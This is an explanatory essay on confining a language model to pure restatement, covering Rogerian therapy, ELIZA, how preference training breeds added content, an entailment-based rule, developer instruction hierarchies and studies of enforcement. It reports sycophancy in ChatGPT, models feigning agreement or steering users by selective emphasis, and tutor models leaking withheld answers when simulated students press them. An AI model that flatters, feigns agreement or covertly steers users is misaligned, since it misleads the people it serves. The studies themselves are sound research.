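# Keeping a language model to a purely reflective role: restating without adding ideas, feigning agreement or steering

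## What a reflective role is and why people ask a model to keep to it

A language model in a reflective role restates what the user has said and adds no ideas, advice or opinions of its own. Suppose a teacher types: "I'm thinking of leaving my job at the school. I'm tired all the time and I haven't told my husband. Don't advise me, just say back what I've said." The model replies: "You're thinking of leaving your job at the school. You're tired all the time, and you haven't told your husband. It takes real courage to admit that. Maybe you could set aside an evening this week to talk it through with him." The first two sentences are a restatement, meaning every claim in them follows from what the teacher said. The last two add a compliment and a suggestion that she didn't ask for.

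Many users would welcome both. But the teacher may now spend her evening on how to break the news to her husband, when she wanted to think about the school. If she keeps the conversation as a diary, a month later she may think the plan to talk to him was her own.

### Rogers and the counsellor as mirror

The practice of helping people by restating what they say owes most to the American psychologist Carl Rogers, who developed client-centred therapy (at first called "nondirective" therapy) in the 1940s. In *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, Rogers (1946) listed the conditions under which he thought it worked. The counsellor shows understanding by reflecting and clarifying the client's attitudes, accepts them with "neither approval nor disapproval", and refrains from "questioning, probing, blame, interpretation, advice, suggestion, persuasion, reassurance". Rogers favoured this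 restraint because he believed that clients have a strong drive towards maturity, know which concerns they are ready to explore, and reach truer insights than a therapist could give them. Someone who sets up a reflective model need not share this belief, but without it they need another reason to withhold advice, such as the user's wish.

*Behind the Mirror* (Arnold, 2014) recounts that in 1942 Rogers allowed therapists to offer "clarifications" only if these consisted entirely of what the client had already said and clarified an insight the client had already had. A therapist who noticed a pattern in the client's troubles was to keep quiet about it. Four years later Rogers and Jonathan Wallen, writing for counsellors of returning soldiers, allowed only two responses, a brief "I see" or "yes" and the reflection of feeling. One of their own examples goes slightly beyond what the client expressed.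 For a client who feels that his wife is inconsiderate, they proposed "You feel that she is pretty selfish", which is a harsher description.

Decades later, in *Empathic*, Rogers recalled that the word "reflect" had come to make him cringe and that others had caricatured his method as repeating the client's last words. The practice he describes there goes beyond restating. In his example, a man in a group speaks vaguely ill of his father, and the facilitator suggests that he might be angry, then dissatisfied, then disappointed. The man seizes on "disappointed" as the right word, though the facilitator supplied it. Arnold reads this later practice as "testing understandings", in which the therapist offers a tentative version for the client to correct. This also eases an older worry that a therapist who only reflects, hiding every thought of their own, is being insincere.

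In its most developed form, the tradition that gave the reflective role its name goes beyond restatement. Counsellors now distinguish simple reflections, which add little or no meaning, from complex ones, which add meaning or emphasis. A strict reflective role allows at most the simple kind. The closest precedent for this strict role is probably "Absolute Listening", a set of instructions for lay helpers that Eugene Gendlin wrote with Hendricks and that Rogers quotes with approval. The listener says the other person's point back step by step and never imposes "anything that person didn't express". Even here, the listener mostly paraphrases and keeps the speaker's own words for "the touchy main things".

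### ELIZA

Twenty years after Rogers's list, Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in *ELIZA* (1966) a program that used rules to turn a typed sentence into a reply. A script made it respond roughly as a Rogerian therapist would. The program scanned the sentence for keywords. Each keyword led to templates that cut the sentence into numbered parts, and each template came with patterns for putting the parts back together.

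One template is (0 YOU 0 ME), where each 0 stands for any number of words. It splits "It seems that you hate me" into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The matching response pattern is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU). The program drops the first part, replaces the 3 with the third, and prints WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU. The same rule would work with any other verb in place of "hate". Weizenbaum compares this to a foreigner with a good ear who understands only "I am" in "I am very unhappy these days" and politely asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days.

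ELIZA could hardly originate an idea, because every word it printed came either from the user or from a stock phrase that a person had put in its script. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) stresses that the program had no means of assigning meaning to the conversation. Weizenbaum chose the therapeutic setting because it leaves the user to supply that meaning.

ELIZA's stock phrases could still add meaning that the user had not expressed. In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, a young woman types that her boyfriend says she is depressed, and the program prints I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED, treating his claim as fact. Near the end she types "Bullies", and the program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. When ELIZA found no keyword, it could fall back on a remark built from an earlier sentence, which is very likely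 what happened here. The program had not connected the boyfriend with bullying, but a reader, and presumably the young woman, can hardly help doing so.

*ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how a team ran the original code with a corrected copy of the 1966 script and reproduced the program's lines in this exchange, except in two places. The woman's lines are less reliable as a record. Berry and Ciston (2024) found earlier versions in which her lines differ, and hand-edited records which indicate that someone tidied the text before publication.

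Users nevertheless credited the program with understanding. The usual evidence is a story about Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build the program and knew it was a machine, but asked him to leave the room after she had typed a few sentences to it. The general tendency to ascribe understanding to computer systems is now called the "ELIZA effect". The story is weak evidence because it is a single anecdote told by the inventor, and wanting privacy while typing is not quite the same as believing that the machine understands. Shrager quotes a more direct remark from the 1966 paper, that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human.

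Weizenbaum gives the example of a patient who tells a psychiatrist about a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats". The patient assumes that the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking, and this assumption keeps up the sense of being heard. A person can therefore feel well understood even when the listener understands nothing, so the feeling alone is poor evidence that a reflection was faithful.

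### Who asks for the role now

ELIZA could do little except hand users' words back to them, whereas a current language model can produce an opinion or a plan on nearly anything, and some users want it to hold back. People who keep journals may want their entries read back to them so that they can hear what they think. Others want to talk something through without getting more advice. A novelist may use a model to keep track of a plot but want to invent every turn of it alone. A school may want a tutor that never supplies the answer, and studies have examined what such tutors do.

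These users mean different things by a mirror. In April 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, conceded that recent updates had made the personality of GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, "too sycophant-y and annoying". Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to fit its replies to the user's views or wish for approval at the expense of accuracy or judgement. TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (2025) offered readers a workaround in the meantime, a viral prompt called "Absolute Mode" by the Reddit user MrJaxendale. It tells the model to drop filler, emotional softening, questions, offers and suggestions, and to stop once it has delivered the material. It also contains the line "Never mirror the user's present diction, mood, or affect."

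The Absolute Mode prompt bans suggestions and flattery, but it is a poor fit for someone who wants a reflective model. It still has the model supply information, only without ornament, and it calls for "blunt, directive phrasing aimed at cognitive rebuilding", which is meant to change how the user thinks. Its ban on mirroring concerns style. A user on OpenAI's community forum asked for nearly the reverse in a post titled *ChatGPT Needs to Stop Simulating Empathy by Overwriting the User’s Voice*, saying that the model should match the user's tone and formality, let the user lead, and not "guide, soothe, or correct" the user's inner world. "Be a mirror" can therefore mean "give me back my content" or "talk the way I talk", and a model can do either without the other. For example, a flat, formal restatement of an angry message keeps the content but loses the angry tone.

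### Why a trained model tends to add something

Developers make an instruction-following model in stages, and each of them pulls away from bare restatement.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. When someone in that writing describes a problem, the text that follows usually adds something new, such as an answer, a similar story or an objection, and seldom restates what the person said. The model also learns to copy text very well, so if it struggles to keep to a reflective role, the reason is usually that it tends to add things, and rarely that it is unable to restate.

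Developers next do instruction tuning, in which they train the model on requests paired with good responses. Most requests ask for something the user does not yet have, and a good response provides it. A reply that only restated the request would look like a failure among such examples.

Then developers train the model on human preferences. Raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one, and a second model learns to give each reply a score, r, that predicts their choices. The standard formula for the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

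P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose raters prefer a restatement with a kind remark attached to the bare restatement 60 times in 100. That corresponds to a difference in score of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Developers then train the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty of weight β for drifting from its earlier behaviour. In the exact solution, the odds of the kinder reply against the bare one grow by a factor of e^(0.41/β), which is about 58 when β is 0.1. A model that used to give the two replies equally often would now choose the bare one about once in 59 times. These numbers are only illustrative, and real training stops short of the exact solution, but they show how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model. If raters slightly prefer agreement, the same process produces sycophancy.

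A fair objection is that raters should mark down a kind remark when the user has asked the model to "just say back what I've said", and that a model trained on enough such cases should learn to leave the remark out. Whether it does depends on how often such requests appeared in training and how literally raters took them, and developers seldom publish either. Many developers also train models by reinforcement on problems with checkable answers, where a model gets no reward for only restating the problem.

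The last pressure is the system prompt, the instructions that a developer or business gives the model before the conversation begins. It doesn't change what the model learned in training. Developers of general-purpose products commonly use it to ask for a helpful and friendly assistant, so a user who wants only reflection is asking for an exception. Someone who controls the system prompt can put the reflective rule there instead, which removes this pressure but leaves the others in place.

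### Three separate demands

The wish for a model that only reflects contains three demands, which the teacher's message can help to tell apart.

The first requirement is that the model add no content, meaning any claim, cause, feeling, evaluation or suggestion that does not follow from the user's words. The teacher said that she was tired and that she was thinking of leaving. "You want to leave because the job has worn you out" sounds like a paraphrase, but it fails because it adds that the job tired her and that her tiredness is why she is thinking of leaving.

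The second demand is that the model not feign agreement. Feigned agreement is agreement, approval or shared feeling that follows the user's stance instead of expressing an assessment the model gives consistently. Suppose the model replies "Yes, exactly" and then repeats her three statements word for word. This adds nothing new about her life. But if she would have got the same "Yes, exactly" after writing that she was determined to stay, the words don't tell her whether either plan is good, and she might rely on them anyway. Rogers and Wallen's permitted "yes" carries the same risk, since a client can mistake a sign of attention for assent. The compliment on her courage breaks both demands, because it adds an evaluation she did not make and gives approval she did not ask for.

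The third demand is that the model not steer. Steering is a systematic influence on where the user's thinking goes, whether or not anyone intended it. The reply "You haven't told your husband" adds no claim and expresses no approval, but it picks one of her three statements and passes over the other two. A model that regularly picked out the remarks about her marriage could turn a conversation about work into one about her husband without ever offering an opinion. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, critics asked Rogers a similar question, whether a therapist can be a perfect mirror without selecting and interpreting what to reflect, and he conceded that no one can be totally nondirective. If the same is true of models, they can meet the third demand only to a degree, while they could, at least on paper, meet the first completely.

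Few users need all three restrictions equally. The school's tutor has to withhold the answer but is supposed to steer the pupil towards it. The novelist cares most that the model adds no content and may not mind some praise. Someone who wants to be heard might even welcome a sympathetic word, as long as no advice follows. The journal keeper probably needs the strictest limits, because an added idea, a word of approval or a slanted restatement can each end up in the record as the writer's own state of mind.

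## Writing the rule: what counts as restating and what counts as adding

The instruction "only reflect" doesn't define the difference between restating and adding. Suppose someone types "I can't face Monday" and the model replies "You're dreading going back to work." One reader might call that a reflection, while another might object that the user mentioned neither dread nor work. The instruction gives no way to decide between them, so the model has no definite rule to follow and nobody can check whether it complied.

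Counsellors' use of the word "reflection" makes this worse. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026) had language models score about 2,000 hours of therapy transcripts. They defined a reflection as a response that "mirrors or builds upon" what the client has just said. This definition covers both simple reflections and complex ones, which add meaning, and the models did not have to score the two separately. A model that learned the word from writing like this could infer a feeling in every reply and still be reflecting as counsellors use the term.

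Models also seldom stop at paraphrasing. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the phrases of supportive replies into ten "tactics", including paraphrasing, advice, questioning and validation, which means approving of or normalising someone's view or feeling, as in "You're not overreacting." When three models answered 1,000 Reddit posts, at least 95 per cent of each model's replies contained a paraphrase and at least 89 per cent contained validation. The two alternated so freely that the researchers' template for a typical reply groups them into a single opening block, with advice, information and more paraphrase later. Newer models have since replaced these three, and nobody had asked them to only paraphrase, so the figures show what they did by default rather than whether they would follow such an instruction.

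The annotators in that study marked phrases rather than whole sentences because one sentence can contain several tactics. A rule for a reflective role also needs to work at the level of phrases. For example, "It makes sense that you're tired" both restates the tiredness and approves of it.

### What every restatement changes

People change what they restate even when they try not to. In a classic 1979 study, the sociologists John Heritage and Rod Watson examined what they called formulations, the points in a conversation where someone sums up the talk so far. They argued that every formulation preserves part of the earlier talk, deletes part and transforms part. If a model tells the teacher who hasn't spoken to her husband "You're worn out and thinking of leaving", it preserves the plan to leave, deletes the mention of her husband, and transforms "tired all the time" into "worn out".

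A rule can't forbid all change, because even a word-for-word echo has to swap the pronouns, and that can alter the meaning. If someone writes "I'm a terrible mother" and the model echoes "You're a terrible mother", the echo turns her confession into an accusation. "You say you're a terrible mother" avoids that, though it may sound as if the model doubts her. Whoever writes the rule has to decide which deletions and transformations are acceptable.

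Counselling researchers already sort rewordings of what a client said by how much they add. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions two of the tools for this, MISC and MITI. Both are schemes for coding sessions of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out the client's own reasons for changing a habit such as smoking. One of the coders' examples of a simple reflection is "You're furious about this", although the client never used the word "furious". That is reasonable for their purpose, since naming the anger of a plainly angry person adds hardly anything. But it may add a good deal for someone who keeps a journal, because she may have written three angry paragraphs without concluding that she was angry, and "furious" is stronger than "cross" or "fed up".

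The coders' scores also favour the opposite of what a reflective role needs. One measure evaluators use is the percentage of reflections that were complex, and in motivational interviewing a higher percentage counts as better practice. One of the artificial counsellors that Zhu and colleagues tested had a prompt that emphasised both reflective listening and drawing out talk in favour of change. Someone who copies "use reflective listening" into a system prompt may therefore get a model that nudges the user.

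### Defining restatement by entailment

Logic offers a firmer line. A text T entails a claim H if H is true in every situation in which T is true. A reply R is then a restatement of a user's message U if

for every claim c in R, U entails c.

Every judge asks the same question about a claim: could the user's words be true and the claim false? If so, the claim is added content. A woman can truthfully say "My boyfriend says I'm depressed" without being depressed, so ELIZA's line about being sorry to hear that she was depressed adds content. "You want to leave because the job has worn you out" does too, since the teacher's tiredness might come from a new baby.

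Taken alone, though, the definition allows replies that few users would accept as bare restatement. "I'm tired all the time" entails "You're sometimes tired", which plays down the complaint. In logic, any claim P also entails "P or Q", so "I might leave" entails "You might leave or go part-time", and going part-time is a new idea. "Either you'll tell your husband or you won't" is always true, so every message entails it, yet it raises a choice the teacher may not have been considering. To be workable, the rule must also require the reply to take its subject matter from the user's words and keep the user's markers of degree and doubt, such as "always" and "maybe".

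Combining statements also causes problems. Suppose a user writes that her sister's wedding is in Cork on the 4th and, much later, that she has promised to work in Leeds all that day. "You can't do both" follows from the two statements together, but she may not have realized it, so by Rogers's 1942 standard the model should not say it. People who think aloud often contradict themselves. "I love him" and "I don't love him" can't both be true, so in classical logic the pair entails every claim. Both problems mostly disappear if each claim in the reply has to follow from a single statement by the user. The model can then restate "I love him" and "I don't love him" one after the other and leave the user to deal with the contradiction.

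Entailment is a less reliable test when language means more than it literally states. "I could scream" does not entail that the speaker is angry. "I'm drowning at work" is literally false, and "You're overwhelmed at work" picks one reading of it, when the user may have meant that she is failing or that nobody is helping her. The safest course is to repeat the metaphor unchanged, as in Absolute Listening. There is no similar remedy for tone. If a user writes "My boss has done it again, bless him", the reply "Your boss has done it again" makes no false claim but loses the sarcasm. The reply "Your boss has annoyed you again" keeps some of the feeling but adds a claim.

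Researchers who build inference tests for computers often use a weaker relation, under which T entails H if a typical reader of T would conclude that H is most likely true. A looser rule based on this definition would let a model answer "I could scream" with "You're angry". But each verdict would then depend on the judge's idea of a typical reader and on how likely the judge thinks H must be.

### Seven replies to one message

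A user might write, "My brother wants to move back in with me. He stayed for a year last time and never paid rent. I told him I'd think about it. Mum says family comes first. I keep finding reasons not to call him back."

Under a strict rule, the reply may contain only claims that each follow from a single sentence of the user's, in the same words or plain synonyms. Under a loose rule, the model may also combine sentences and state what a typical reader would infer is most likely true. It still may not offer causes, advice or approval, and it may ask only whether its restatement is right.

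| Kind of reply | Example | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim echo | All five sentences, with "I" and "my" changed to "you" and "your" | Passes | Passes |
| Paraphrase | "Your brother would like to live with you again. Last time he was there for a year and paid no rent. You said you'd consider it. Your mum's view is that family comes first. You keep finding reasons not to ring him back." | Passes | Passes |
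| Summary | "Your brother wants to move back in and you haven't given him an answer." | Fails | Passes |
| Named emotion | "You're dreading that call." | Fails | Borderline |
| Causal interpretation | "You don't want him back because he never paid rent." | Fails | Fails |
| Open question | "What would it be like to have him there again?" | Fails | Fails |
| Validation | "Anyone would hesitate after last time." | Fails | Fails |

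The paraphrase passes narrowly. Replacing "finding reasons" with "making excuses" would turn it into an accusation. The summary fails the strict rule because the user might have texted her brother an answer. Her third and fifth sentences together make that unlikely, but they don't rule it out.

The summary also drops the rent and the mother, and neither rule forbids that. A model could satisfy both rules by replying only "Your mum says family comes first." The strict rule therefore needs a clause requiring the model to restate all of the user's statements in order. That would be tedious for a message of two thousand words, so a looser rule might require only the main points, but someone then has to decide what those are. That choice can steer the user, so it needs its own tests.

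Dread might keep someone from phoning a brother, but so might guilt, resentment or being busy. If the user had written that her stomach turns over whenever his name comes up on her phone, more readers would accept "dreading" as a restatement. A loose rule should state in advance how to classify doubtful cases, and it makes sense to count them as added content, because the user asked for restraint.

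The causal reply is the most tempting failure. Many readers would probably guess that the unpaid rent explains the delay, so the reply might well pass a test based on what a typical reader would infer. The loose rule therefore has to ban causes explicitly. The open question needs its own clause because it asserts nothing and so passes the entailment test, yet it leads the user to imagine her brother's return when she might have gone on to talk about the call she hasn't made. "What are you afraid will happen?" would be worse because it also presupposes that she is afraid.

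A strict rule built from these points could run as follows:

> Restate everything I say, in order, and add nothing. Each phrase of yours must follow from one statement of mine that you could quote. Keep my figures of speech and words like "always" and "maybe". Don't name a feeling, cause or judgement that I haven't named. Don't agree, praise, sympathise, advise or ask questions.

Some evidence supports keeping the rule this short. When Chen and colleagues refined their prompts, they found that making the model cite specific cues in the conversation gave more consistent scores, and that simpler definitions reduced noise more than elaborate ones. Their models were scoring replies, not writing them, so we can only guess whether the findings carry over. Still, they favour asking the model for a quotable source over listing every phrase it should avoid.

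A model may still break a rule that people can check. Gueorguieva and colleagues gave their models a 150-word limit, and GPT-4 Turbo's replies averaged 234, though anyone can detect this kind of violation by counting the words.

### Whether the developers permit the role

Anyone who writes such a rule is instructing a model that already has instructions from the company that developed it. OpenAI publishes its instructions in the Model Spec, and the October 2025 edition ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, the instructions of developers (the customers who build products on the model) and then those of users. Guidelines, which context alone can override, come last. A model should follow a developer's instruction unless it conflicts with a rule from OpenAI, and a user's instruction unless it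 conflicts with a rule from OpenAI or a developer's instruction.

Under this scheme, a developer may assign a reflective role, and a user may do so unless the developer has set up something incompatible. For example, a shop's customer-service bot may not take on the role if a user asks. OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the ranking with either update.

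Under the first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), a model should paraphrase, summarise or translate user-supplied text on request, even where other rules would bar the content, so long as it adds no "significant, new information". It should also change only what the user asked it to change. The word "significant" makes this looser than entailment, because a small inference about someone's mood might not count. In a live chat, the draft also let the model point out that the text needed changes, which a strict reflective role rules out. Developers could suppress such remarks with a proposed setting called "interactive". The October 2025 edition lists only a limit on length among its settings, so a developer who wants bare output now has to ask for it in words. The exception for restating lasted at least into the February 2025 edition. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists a rule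 from that edition to comply with requests to transform restricted or sensitive content.

OpenAI's rule about agendas covers less than a user might hope, because a model with no agenda can still steer through what it selects. In the 2024 draft of the Model Spec, OpenAI told the model to have no "agenda to change the user's perspective" and to "inform, not influence". OpenAI again wanted models to avoid steering users with an agenda when it introduced the February 2025 edition in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

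A ban on flattery doesn't produce reflection either. The Decoder quoted OpenAI's hope that its models would behave like a "firm sounding board" and not a "sponge that doles out praise", but such a sounding board gives honest feedback. A model that followed this rule alone would drop the compliment on the teacher's courage and might replace it with criticism of her plan. thezvi lists the ban at user level, so users and developers can explicitly override it, including by asking for no feedback at all.

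*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude. It tells Claude not to flatter or manipulate users. It also lists selective emphasis among the ways Claude might create a false impression. This applies to restatement, because a reply made up entirely of the user's own claims can mislead by leaving some of them out. Businesses that build on Claude may restrict what it does for legitimate reasons, and users may adjust its behaviour within the limits those businesses set, so either can assign it a reflective role.

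*The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by thezvi, explains that Anthropic uses the term "performative assertions" for what Claude says as a devil's advocate or another character, and does not treat these as lies. This exemption is hard to extend to a "Yes, exactly" from a model in an assigned reflective role, because it depends on both sides understanding that the words are not the model's own view. A user who asked for restatement didn't ask for a character who agrees with her, and she may well take the "yes" at face value. Restatements are not performative either. "You're thinking of leaving your job" is a claim about what the user said, and it can be right or wrong.

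### Where the rule gives way

Users change their minds, and the woman with the brother may ask, twenty messages later, "Do you think I should let him move in?" A strict restatement, "You're asking whether you should let him move in", is accurate but likely to annoy her. Under OpenAI's ranking, a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same level, so her question probably lifts the rule if she set it herself, but a developer's rule still stands.

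But many questions in journals aren't requests. OpenAI gives quoted text no authority by default, so a model shouldn't treat "What do I do now?" inside a quoted diary entry as an instruction. The same words typed directly into the chat are ambiguous. The rule can resolve this by having the model keep restating until the user types a release phrase, such as "step out".

False statements are harder to restate. Suppose a user writes "Antibiotics will clear up this flu." If the model replies "Antibiotics will clear up your flu", it asserts something false, because antibiotics don't work on viruses. "You expect antibiotics to clear up your flu" is true and adds nothing. A rule should therefore require the model to attribute beliefs to the user. This keeps the reply truthful, but a user may still take an uncorrected restatement for agreement.

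That risk is serious with some users. If a man writes that his neighbours are sending him messages through the radiator, simply repeating the claim would look like confirmation. In October 2025 OpenAI added examples for users who show signs of delusions or mania, in which the model acknowledges the person's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate ideas. OpenAI announced that the August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises more generally. One workable compromise is to correct a falsehood only when acting on it could damage the user's health, finances or legal position, and to attribute other errors to the user when restating them. The novelist, whose notes are fiction, would want no corrections.

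Users cannot remove the exception for danger. The list by thezvi separates the rules against encouraging self-harm and in favour of trying to prevent imminent real-world harm from those that users can override. In the 2024 draft, OpenAI asked the model to give people who discuss their mental health room to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and provide crisis resources where they apply. It also told the model not to pretend to know what the user is going through. A strictly reflective model would easily follow that last instruction but fail to follow the others. For users aged 13 to 17, the December 2025 update told the model to encourage involving parents or other trusted adults when credible risks arise. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to point users to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever a business has instructed. Both companies therefore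 permit a reflective role only with exceptions.

The threshold for leaving the role still matters, because people say "I could kill her" about a sister without meaning it. A model that left the role at every such phrase would be little use to anyone who wanted to write about dark feelings. The rule can require the model to restate these phrases and to leave the role when the user's words suggest a present risk to someone's life, though the model will sometimes misjudge which case applies.

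The model should say when it steps out of the reflective role, whatever the reason. It could open every sentence that is not a restatement with a fixed label such as "Outside the reflection:" and return to the role in its next reply. This agrees with OpenAI's general instruction that a model should say when it can't follow an instruction and still follow the others. The label also keeps a journal keeper from later mistaking the model's advice for her own thinking, and it lets a checker apply the entailment test to every unlabelled sentence. The checker must also confirm that each labelled sentence had one of the permitted grounds, because otherwise a model could meet the rule by labelling all of its advice.

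## Choosing how to enforce the rule: instructions, fixed moves, training, checkers and copying

To make a model follow the rule, a user in an ordinary chat can do little more than type it in. A developer can also make the model pick from a short list of permitted moves before it writes, run each draft through a checker, or show only the user's own words. Training requires access to the model's weights or a paid fine-tuning service.

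The most useful measurements come from studies of two related problems, in which language models act as therapists or as tutors told to withhold an answer they know. The tutor is the closer case, since it has to hold back content it could easily supply. But a tutor withholds one known answer, which a checker can look for, while a reflective model has to leave out everything the user didn't say. On the other hand, pupils often press a tutor for the answer, and someone who has asked only for reflection has less reason to keep pressing for advice.

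### Instructions in the system prompt

A system prompt is the weakest method because it only adds text to the model's input, and the model can still generate any reply. It takes almost no work to set up and leaves the replies as fluent as before.

An instruction to only reflect has to override a model's strong tendency to advise, affirm and reassure. For *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (2025), Scholich, Barr and colleagues had 17 licensed therapists type replies to two scripted scenarios, one about a relationship and one about depression and social anxiety. They sent the same messages to the May 2024 versions of popular chatbots. On average, the chatbots made 7.4 suggestions per interaction, compared with the therapists' 3.0. They also affirmed something about the client more often (2.3 times against 0.8), reassured more often (1.6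 against 0.2), and wrote more than three times as many words. Nobody had told the chatbots to hold back, so these figures show only their default behavior. Because the therapists made suggestions too, telling a model to behave like a good therapist means asking it for some advice.

In *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*, Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models play therapists, then automatically sorted the replies into 13 techniques. When clients shared emotions, the models tended to offer problem-solving advice, as human therapists do in poor sessions. The researchers then told the models to "focus less on offering possible solutions to the client's problem". The instruction helped with GPT-4 but had inconsistent effects on the other three. All four models are now several generations old and the sorting was rough, so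 the result is mainly of historical interest, but it suggests that a prompt that works on one model may do little on another.

Failures to follow instructions are easier to measure in tutor models, because a revealed answer is easier to spot than advice. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, gave tutor models the solutions to maths problems, instructed them not to reveal them, and had simulated students press for the answers. With one set of prepared student messages, a small Llama model gave the answer away in 40 per cent of conversations and a small Qwen model in 75 per cent. GPT-5 withheld direct answers much more reliably, though its hints sometimes made the answer too obvious. A newer model with a reflective prompt might fail in a similar way, never writing "you should" but choosing a paraphrase that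 makes the advice plain.

#### Long conversations

Even a model that rarely breaks the rule may break it over a long series of replies. Suppose it does so in 2 replies out of 100, and each reply is independent of the others. The chance that n replies in a row all follow the rule is 0.98ⁿ, which is 82 per cent for ten replies and 36 per cent for fifty. Someone who uses the model for journaling every evening would probably get a reply that breaks the rule within a couple of months.

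In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, when a larger Qwen model gave the answer away, it did so after about ten turns on average. A five-turn test could have missed many of these failures. But the students were pressing the model for the answer, so their persistence may explain the late failures better than the length of the conversation does.

In *Move by Move*, Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from long sessions in which nobody was trying to break a rule. They had language models act as therapists and told a simulated patient to send at least 40 messages. The therapist's system prompt allowed one move per turn, such as asking a question or reflecting, and prohibited combining several. Another model labelled the moves in each turn, adding a second label only if a separate clause did a separate job. Turns averaged 1.26 moves. Since each turn could have at most three labels,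 somewhere between an eighth and a quarter of the turns broke the prohibition.

When the same models wrote single replies within transcripts of real therapy, the average was only 1.07. Length may explain the difference, but the real transcripts also gave the models a human therapist's turns to imitate. Baldo and colleagues found that these turns mattered a great deal. The models would continue an exercise that a human therapist had started, but hardly ever started one themselves.

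If models tend to continue what is already in the conversation, slips are not independent, and the calculation above is too simple. A suggestion in the twelfth reply becomes part of the text the model continues, especially if the user responds to it. The same tendency could help, since a developer can open the conversation with a few sample exchanges in which every reply is a pure restatement. Developers can also attach the rule to each new message so that it is never far back in the text. Both measures take little effort and seem sensible, but Baldo and colleagues tested neither.

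### A fixed menu of moves

A developer can also make the model name its next move before it writes. The usual way is to define each move as a "tool", a function that the model calls by name. The model might call "restate", for example. The tool can return a reminder of what that move allows, and the model then writes its message. The program can log the call so that a reader can later see which move the model chose.

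*Move by Move* is the most detailed test of this method. The researchers, most of whom work for Sword Health, which sells health care, worked with psychologists to define ten moves. In plain terms, these are asking questions, showing shared understanding, interpreting, challenging, teaching about psychology, planning actions, building skills, setting goals, supporting change, and checking how the therapy itself is going. "Shared understanding" covers reflecting and paraphrasing as well as validation. "Interpreting" means offering the therapist's own idea about a cause, meaning or pattern, so it is one of the moves a reflective model most needs to avoid.

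Five licensed psychologists who had not designed the scheme labelled 2,620 therapist turns from 55 real and simulated sessions. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.652 for shared understanding and 0.454 for interpretation. The first figure doesn't tell us how well people can recognise a bare restatement, because the category also includes validation. The second is discouraging for anyone who wants to ban interpretation. These psychologists had a detailed manual and a round of training, and they still agreed only moderately on which turns contained it.

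The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra write the next therapist turn at each point in the real transcripts. Each model also led 40 simulated sessions from the start. A DeepSeek model sorted all the turns and agreed with the psychologists about as well as they agreed with one another. The table gives the percentage of turns that contained each of four moves, averaged over the three models.

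| Move | Human therapists | Models in real transcripts, no menu | Same, with menu | Models leading sessions, no menu | Same, with menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | 27.4 | 64.4 | 44.1 | 46.0 | 43.2 |
| Shared understanding | 56.6 | 18.2 | 36.4 | 44.8 | 49.4 |
| Interpreting | 3.4 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Planning actions | 4.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 7.1 |

In the real transcripts, the models without a menu asked questions more than twice as often as the human therapists and showed shared understanding about a third as often. Across all categories, the average absolute gap between the models' percentages and the humans' was 7.83 percentage points without the menu. Offering the menu of moves as tools cut the gap by nearly half, to 4.18 points. Putting the same descriptions of the moves in the system prompt instead cut it by about 7 per cent, to 7.28 points.

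The models varied widely around this average. The menu cut the distance by about three quarters for GPT 5.6 Terra but by only a fifth for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It's also unclear which part of the method caused the improvement. The models with tools were told to call at least one move on every turn, so the benefit may come from having to choose a move, whatever the format. If so, a developer could get much of it by making the model write a move's name at the top of each draft and removing that line before the user sees it.

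The menu was meant to make models resemble human therapists, who interpret, teach and plan. That aim can conflict with a reflective role. With the menu, interpretation stayed at 14.3 per cent of turns in the sessions that the models led. In the real transcripts it rose from 1.6 to 4.3 per cent, which brought the models closer to the human figure but further from pure reflection. Baldo and colleagues say that matching human practice doesn't certify a model as competent or safe.

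Their system prompt also discouraged restatement. It forbade the model to quote the patient word for word and told it to dig into specifics, explore underlying emotions and connect what the patient said to patterns. A model that follows such a prompt will ask many questions and offer some interpretations. Scholich and colleagues found the opposite fault in the chatbots of 2024, which asked clients to elaborate about half as often as the therapists did. So asking too many questions is probably not a fixed trait of language models, and a different prompt might bring back the excess advice. Every version of the test used the same basic prompt, so this problem doesn't undermine the comparison between the menu and plain text.

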